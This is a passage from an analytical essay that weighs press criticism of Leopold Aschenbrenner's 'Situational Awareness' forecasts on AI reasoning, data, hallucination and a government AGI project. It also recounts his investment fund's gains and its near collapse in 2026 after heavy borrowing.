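Kannegieter first disputed the claim in "Situational Awareness" that GPT-4 matched a smart high-school student. Kannegieter thought that measuring both on one scale concealed what models lacked. High-school students can drive, and people can trust them not to invent court cases or recommend putting glue on pizza, but most can't write a grocery list in iambic pentameter, as a model can. Aschenbrenner had conceded that the comparison was flawed, but he blamed most of GPT-4's failures on limits that he said unhobbling would remove. Kannegieter objected to his habit of admitting a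 problem and then carrying on as before.

The second leap was that models can reason. Kannegieter stated flatly that they cannot, and cited four kinds of failure:

- A model that had learned "A is B" could not work out that B is A.
- GPT-4 got fewer than one in ten sums right once the numbers reached five digits.
- Models could write code but failed to make simple adjustments to it.
- On the Abstract Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles that avoid language, the best model scored 43% in July 2024, against a human average of 84%.

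The ARC result also counted against Aschenbrenner's claim that "we're literally running out of benchmarks".

Aschenbrenner replied that models had barely begun to think before answering. In Situational Awareness, he estimated that GPT-4 could use a few hundred tokens coherently on a problem, equivalent to a few minutes of human thought. Using millions of tokens, about four orders of magnitude more, would be equivalent to months. In the board game Hex, researchers had found that 1.2 orders of magnitude more computing power during play could replace one order of magnitude in training. If language models behaved similarly, four orders of magnitude of extra thinking would be worth about three of training, roughly the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Kannegieter considered step-by-step reasoning but rejected it because a model would still need common sense to choose the right steps.

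Aschenbrenner was right on this point. Within months OpenAI released o1, a model that uses more computation to reason before it answers, and other laboratories followed. When Aschenbrenner wrote, the best model scored about 60% on GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science questions, and experts in the relevant field scored about 80%. He expected models to master the test within a generation or two. Dubach reports scores of 88.4% for GPT-5 and 94.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

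Models have also moved beyond exam questions to research problems. OpenAI has reported results on long-standing open problems in geometry, cryptography and complexity theory, and in May 2026 one of its models disproved a geometry conjecture that Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The ARC puzzles are now in their third version, which OpenAI uses to test its newer models. Scores on it are not comparable with the 43% that Kannegieter quoted, but the new versions support his narrower point that people could still devise tests.

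The third leap concerned data. Analysts expected high-quality public text to run out by about 2028, and copyright lawsuits could take away some of what laboratories already had. AI-generated text was contaminating the internet. Much expertise had never been written down, including a good deal of what AI researchers know. Kannegieter argued that artificial data was no simple remedy, because nobody could tell whether it resembled the real world without real data to compare it with.

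Aschenbrenner's model for a solution was AlphaGo, a program that learned the game of Go from human experts and then improved by playing against itself. Kannegieter replied that most language tasks lack the clear signal that winning provides in Go. He had found this caveat in a talk that Aschenbrenner cited.

Each man now has some evidence for his view. Dubach writes that recent gains came mainly from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives rewards for success, rather than from more computing power in the initial training on text. Aschenbrenner had guessed that laboratories would get round the data wall in a similar way. Dubach's account also implies that progress has depended less on initial training than Aschenbrenner expected, and Kannegieter's worry remains for work where success is hard to score.

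The last leap was that researchers would solve hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up. Kannegieter counted one mention of the word in 165 pages. He wrote that nobody would get into a self-driving car that was right 90% of the time, and that a research system that built on its own fabrications would soon be useless. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had called hallucination "an inherent feature" of language models.

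Kannegieter expected hallucination to make models useless for research. Aschenbrenner came closest to answering this when he hoped that a little extra training would teach models to check and correct their own work. Of the press's objections, this one has held up best. OpenAI warned that GPT-5 could still invent plausible citations, mechanisms or proofs, and that expert oversight remained essential. But hallucination has not made models useless for research, because people and software can check much of what they produce.

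### How much AI research AI now does

Aschenbrenner's test for AGI was whether AI could do the whole job of an AI researcher. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, reports figures that come close to measuring this. In October, OpenAI's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

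The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Kannegieter would have predicted this unevenness, and a few hours' work is far short of a whole job, but the rate of improvement favours Aschenbrenner's view.

The figures fit the slower of the two schedules in Situational Awareness fairly well. In that schedule, AI systems with blind spots make research 1.5 to 2 times as fast in 2026 or 2027. A year later, they automate more than 90% of the work and triple its pace.

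Some forecasters have moved towards his original date. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November 2026. All of its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. Before the update, the author with the earliest forecast put the chance of its arrival before 2029 at only 50%. The main evidence for the change is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

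Their forecast assumes no large, deliberate slowdown in the work. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies in September to slow down in this way.

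## How did the press treat his call for a government project and his investment firm?

Aschenbrenner's predicted dates for superintelligence matter most for his advice to governments. Leaving it to private companies is very risky if it is a few years away and will decide wars, but governments have time for slower and milder measures if it is decades away. Axios and heise each gave his advice a sentence or two. Hossenfelder gave it a few paragraphs in Nautilus, and Kannegieter explained in Lawfare why he thought it was dangerous.

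### The case for the Project

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argued that a lead of a few months in superintelligence could decide a war, and that the entire US arsenal would probably be obsolete by the early 2030s. He expected key methods to leak to China within two years, and thought a private company probably could not protect a model's weights once China's spies made stealing them their first priority. Protecting the weights would, in his view, take strict vetting, constant monitoring of researchers and guarded data centres, with the intelligence agencies closely involved.

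He also worried that a chief executive with sole control of superintelligence might be able to overthrow the US government, and he compared such control to giving Elon Musk the final say over nuclear weapons. He wrote that courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders have kept the government's power in check for hundreds of years, while the special governance arrangements of AI laboratories "collapsed the first time they were tested". He doubted that ordinary regulation could cope with a year in which the situation might change every week.

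Aschenbrenner also wanted the United States to pool its efforts with allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea, as Churchill and Roosevelt had secretly agreed to do with nuclear weapons. Other countries, including some non-democracies, would get a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects and accepted safety rules. Axios, heise, Hossenfelder and Kannegieter did not mention this offer.

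### How the press presented it

Axios gave the argument two of its ten takeaways, one on the leak to China and one on superintelligence as a defence project, and quoted both without comment. In its closing "Reality check", Axios questioned whether language models would lead to AGI, but not whether China was likely to steal the methods or whether a short lead would decide a war. The article also didn't mention that Aschenbrenner expected the laboratories to merge under government direction, so readers could equally take "national defense project" to mean more money for the Pentagon.

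The reporter at heise found the capitalized name "The Project" a little dubious. The reporter did not explain that the Project is a government programme, and wrote that it could lead to a race with China or to "total war". Aschenbrenner instead gave a Chinese effort to build AGI as one of his reasons for expecting the Project. Readers who relied on heise would have had little basis for judging the proposal.

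Hossenfelder agreed with the prediction, writing in Nautilus that governments badly underestimated how much power a superintelligence would give its owner. Once they understood this, she wrote, they would try to take control of any AGI they could get and severely limit its use. She stressed that she did not want this. She joked that the "quasi-nationalization of AI" would mean that anyone who asked a large system to overthrow the US government would need a security clearance.

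Her argument assumes only that governments dislike rivals for power. She never mentions China, so the argument would hold even if Aschenbrenner were wrong about Chinese espionage. She also thought that people using AI to rule the world were a more urgent problem than AI trying to rule it. One obvious danger of that kind is a government with sole control of superintelligence. Aschenbrenner relied mainly on the constitutional checks that have worked so far. He also expected Congress to be involved, suggested that the Senate confirm the Project's key officials, and thought a coalition of democracies would be a further check.

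*The AI guys meet national security*, a newsletter commentary from June 2024, attacks Aschenbrenner's argument about China. Its author does not want China to rule the world either, but finds fear of "the Reds" a strangely conventional idea in an essay about a world that will soon be unrecognizable. The author asks why superintelligent systems would care about nationalities, and what might happen if their makers taught them that China was the enemy. The author assumes that nobody could control a superintelligence, and regards this as common sense. Aschenbrenner considers control a solvable technical problem, and if he is right, it matters a great deal who builds the first superintelligence.

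One commentator's remarks about American politics are harder to answer. A trillion-dollar cluster needs permits, environmental approval and the tolerance of antitrust regulators, and Aschenbrenner seemed to imagine a "political singularity" in which such obstacles would disappear by about 2027. The commentator also noted that Aschenbrenner expects the first country with superintelligence to be immune to nuclear attack, which would seem to justify a first strike on any rival about to build it.

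Later events support the doubts about Aschenbrenner's political forecasts. Dubach found the forecasts about computing and energy more convincing than those about political coalitions. Aschenbrenner had expected tighter security, but Dubach noted that the United States had instead made commercial deals and loosened export controls.

### Lawfare's warning

Kannegieter thought the deadline was dangerous. Leaders who believe that the next few years will settle a struggle for survival could "rationalize almost anything" to win it. He compared this with the Cold War, when red scares ruined people's lives. The domino theory, the fear that one country's fall to communism would bring down its neighbours, led the United States to support coups in Latin America and to fight in Vietnam. A government that expects AGI within three years might nationalize the laboratories, restrict the role of foreign researchers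 or ban some large models. He argued that such moves could stifle the innovation and cooperation that would solve the hard problems of AI.

He also argued that the right policy would be different if AGI arrived later. AGI in 2037 would still come much sooner than researchers expected in the survey he cited, but it would leave another decade for work on alignment, for building trust between countries and perhaps for new kinds of AI. For comparison, he pointed to 2014, when generative adversarial networks, an early technique for producing artificial images, were new. He agreed with Aschenbrenner that the world was not ready for AGI, and granted that three years would be too short to develop enough safety measures.

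Aschenbrenner had already argued in Situational Awareness that the government would step in sooner or later, and that "earlier seems better". If it waited until the evidence was beyond doubt, he thought, it might step in during the intelligence explosion, after spies had stolen the labs' secrets and model weights. It would need a couple of years beforehand to tighten security, prepare officials and get a merged laboratory working.

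Some of these measures would do much more harm than others if AGI came late. Better security at the laboratories would be useful in 2037 as well as in 2027, and a government could relax it later. Merging companies or driving away foreign researchers would be far harder to undo. Kannegieter's objection is therefore strong against such drastic steps but fairly weak against urgently improving security.

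The risk of acting on a false deadline also applies more to Aschenbrenner's advice than to his prediction. He predicted that Washington would be slow, as it was with the atomic bomb. After Einstein wrote to the president in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 for his research, and the full-scale effort began only in December 1941. By his account, the government would act once most scientists were persuaded, AI was earning large technology companies more than $100 billion a year, and a few demonstrations had frightened people. A government that waited for all this would not be acting on a false deadline, but one that acted a couple of years earlier because of trend lines might be.

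*Against Aschenbrenner* was posted in July 2024 on a forum for effective altruism, a movement to do the most good with limited resources. It argues that by presenting AI as a matter of national security, the series makes the dangerous world Aschenbrenner describes more likely.

A former strategist in the movement made a similar complaint in Goldman's (2025) profile for Fortune, *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*, calling talk of a race "a self-fulfilling prophecy". Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had worked at OpenAI, told Goldman that people who wanted to speed up AI at all costs would use the essay even if Aschenbrenner disagreed with them. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. The idea had reached official Washington within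 months, although that does not prove that Aschenbrenner was responsible.

### The investment firm

Patel asked Aschenbrenner why, if he was right about AGI, share prices did not already reflect it. "It's like asking why the government hasn't nationalized the labs yet," he replied. He believed a small group in San Francisco could see what investors and officials had missed, and he was setting up a firm to invest on that belief.

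Aschenbrenner was open about his investment firm. His "About" page named four anchor investors: Patrick and John Collison, the brothers who founded the payments company Stripe; Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub; and the investor Daniel Gross. He also discussed the firm for eleven minutes in the interview with Patel, calling it "a brain trust on AI" that would help him advise important people as well as make money. If markets recognized AGI tomorrow, he said, "you could maybe make 100x".

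Aschenbrenner outlined a sequence of bets. He said Nvidia, which makes AI chips, had been the obvious bet of the past year, and the opportunity was spreading to chip factories, memory and power companies. Large technology companies such as Google would follow once AI made up enough of their revenue. Eventually he would bet against bonds, because he expected borrowing for AI to push up interest rates. He said the firm would also have to "get it right on nationalization" and would do badly if superintelligence did not arrive within the decade. He described avoiding ruinous losses as "task number one and two".

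The Information's report on the firm, quoted on the forum LessWrong in *jeffreycaruso's Shortform* (jeffreycaruso, 2024), named all four investors and described the firm as a cross between a hedge fund and a think tank, an idea from the interview. The Information also wrote that Aschenbrenner would "back startups", which appears neither on his website nor in what he told Patel about the firm. Goldman reported that the fund had instead bet on publicly traded companies.

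The difference between backing AI startups and buying existing shares matters because money invested in startups directly finances the development of AI, while money spent on existing shares mostly goes to other investors. On LessWrong, jeffreycaruso asked what had happened to Aschenbrenner's concerns about safety, and a user who replied described the firm as venture capital for AGI laboratories.

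### How much his interest mattered

Axios introduced Aschenbrenner as the founder of an AGI investment firm and later called him "not a disinterested party". In Nautilus, Hossenfelder was unsurprised that someone who would profit from AGI arriving soon was predicting it, but she thought his argument worth considering. The heise article mentions near the end that he might profit from continuing hype. Kannegieter wrote that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for a fund based on his thesis, and gave this financial incentive as one reason for intense scrutiny. *The AI guys meet national security* doesn't mention the firm, which is surprising because the commentary criticizes very wealthy people getting wealthier from AI.

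The four articles that mentioned Aschenbrenner's financial interest treated it as a reason to doubt his forecast or his hype. None pointed out that he might also gain from the government project he called for. He expected Congress to spend trillions on chips and power for the Project, and the investments he had discussed with Patel included companies that supply both.

Aschenbrenner's financial interest does not make his argument wrong. Anyone can check the growth in computing power or his arithmetic about gas wells, and Kannegieter's objections would be just as strong if he had no money at stake. The interest matters more where readers have to rely on his word, for example about what insiders believe or how likely the laboratories are to get past the data wall. But he had written of AGI by 2027–2028 in his brainstorming document while he still worked at OpenAI, well before he announced the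 fund. The fund is therefore unlikely to be the source of the forecast, though it may have affected how confidently he presented it.

Having money at stake could also be a reason to be accurate. A spokesperson told Goldman that Aschenbrenner had almost all of his net worth in the fund, and Sholto Douglas, a friend of his and a researcher at Anthropic, said Aschenbrenner was backing his convictions with his own money. But Aschenbrenner had told Patel that a friend joked the firm left him "perfectly hedged", because if AGI did not come, the firm would do badly but he would still be in his twenties and smart.

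### What became of the fund

Aschenbrenner's investment fund, which had the same name as the essay, bet on chip, infrastructure and power companies and against industries that might fall behind. These bets paid off for two years. According to Goldman, the fund managed more than $1.5 billion by October 2025 and had gained 47% after fees in the first half of that year. It returned 439% in the first half of 2026, according to a Financial Times figure cited in The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not*. The article also cites CNBC's report that the fund peaked at $45 billion with only eight employees.

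Aschenbrenner's investment firm nearly collapsed in July 2026. Roytburg (2026), in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*, drew largely on The Wall Street Journal, which reported that he had borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of capital in his main bets. At three dollars borrowed per dollar of capital, a 25% fall in the shares wipes out the investor's own money, and shares in some of the memory-chip companies he favoured fell by 30%. Rival traders worked out what he owned and bet against it. Banks demanded more collateral, so he sold shares to raise it, which pushed prices down further.

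On 30 July Citadel, billionaire Ken Griffin's investment firm, bought most of the public portfolio at more than 10% below market value. The Journal reported that the fund survived with $10 billion and kept its stake in Anthropic. Semafor's *High-flying hedge fund sells holdings to Citadel after AI losses* compared the episode with the 2021 collapse of the investment firm Archegos after similar bets with borrowed money.

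Sen and Saini (2026) reported for Reuters that Aschenbrenner told investors the fund had lost 67% in July but was still up 80% for the year. These figures are consistent because $100 invested in January would have grown to $539 by the end of June and then shrunk to $178. Someone who invested $100 at the end of June would have had $33 left a month later.

Neither the gains nor the losses directly test the forecast. Shares in chip and power companies rise when investors come to expect more spending on AI, so the gains support Aschenbrenner's view that markets had underestimated the boom, but they do not show that the spending will produce AGI. The July losses were so severe because he had borrowed heavily and concentrated his bets. An investor who owned the same shares without debt would also have lost heavily but could have waited for a recovery.

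The losses count against Aschenbrenner's judgement of risk. In 2024, Patel reminded him of investors who were right about the internet but bought and sold at the wrong time, and Aschenbrenner replied that one must be "really, really careful" about risk. In The Free Press' *How to Lose $35 Billion*, the hedge fund manager Cliff Asness mocked him for going "full Kelly", Wall Street slang for seeking the highest possible return regardless of the risk of loss.

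Aschenbrenner soon returned to investing, and on 6 August Stanciuc (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value*, reported a new $400 million bet. Later that month, the US financial regulator demanded information about the fund from banks, according to Fortune's *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness* (2026). Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*, reported that the fund had stopped borrowing and suspended its bets against shares, and that Aschenbrenner was hiring a chief risk officer.

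In the letter, dated 24 November, he predicts superintelligence in 2028. In the 2024 series he expected it by 2030. 晓静 (2026) reports in *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信*, an article for the Chinese company Tencent's news site, that he also predicts the leading laboratories' combined revenue will pass $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about a tenth of that.
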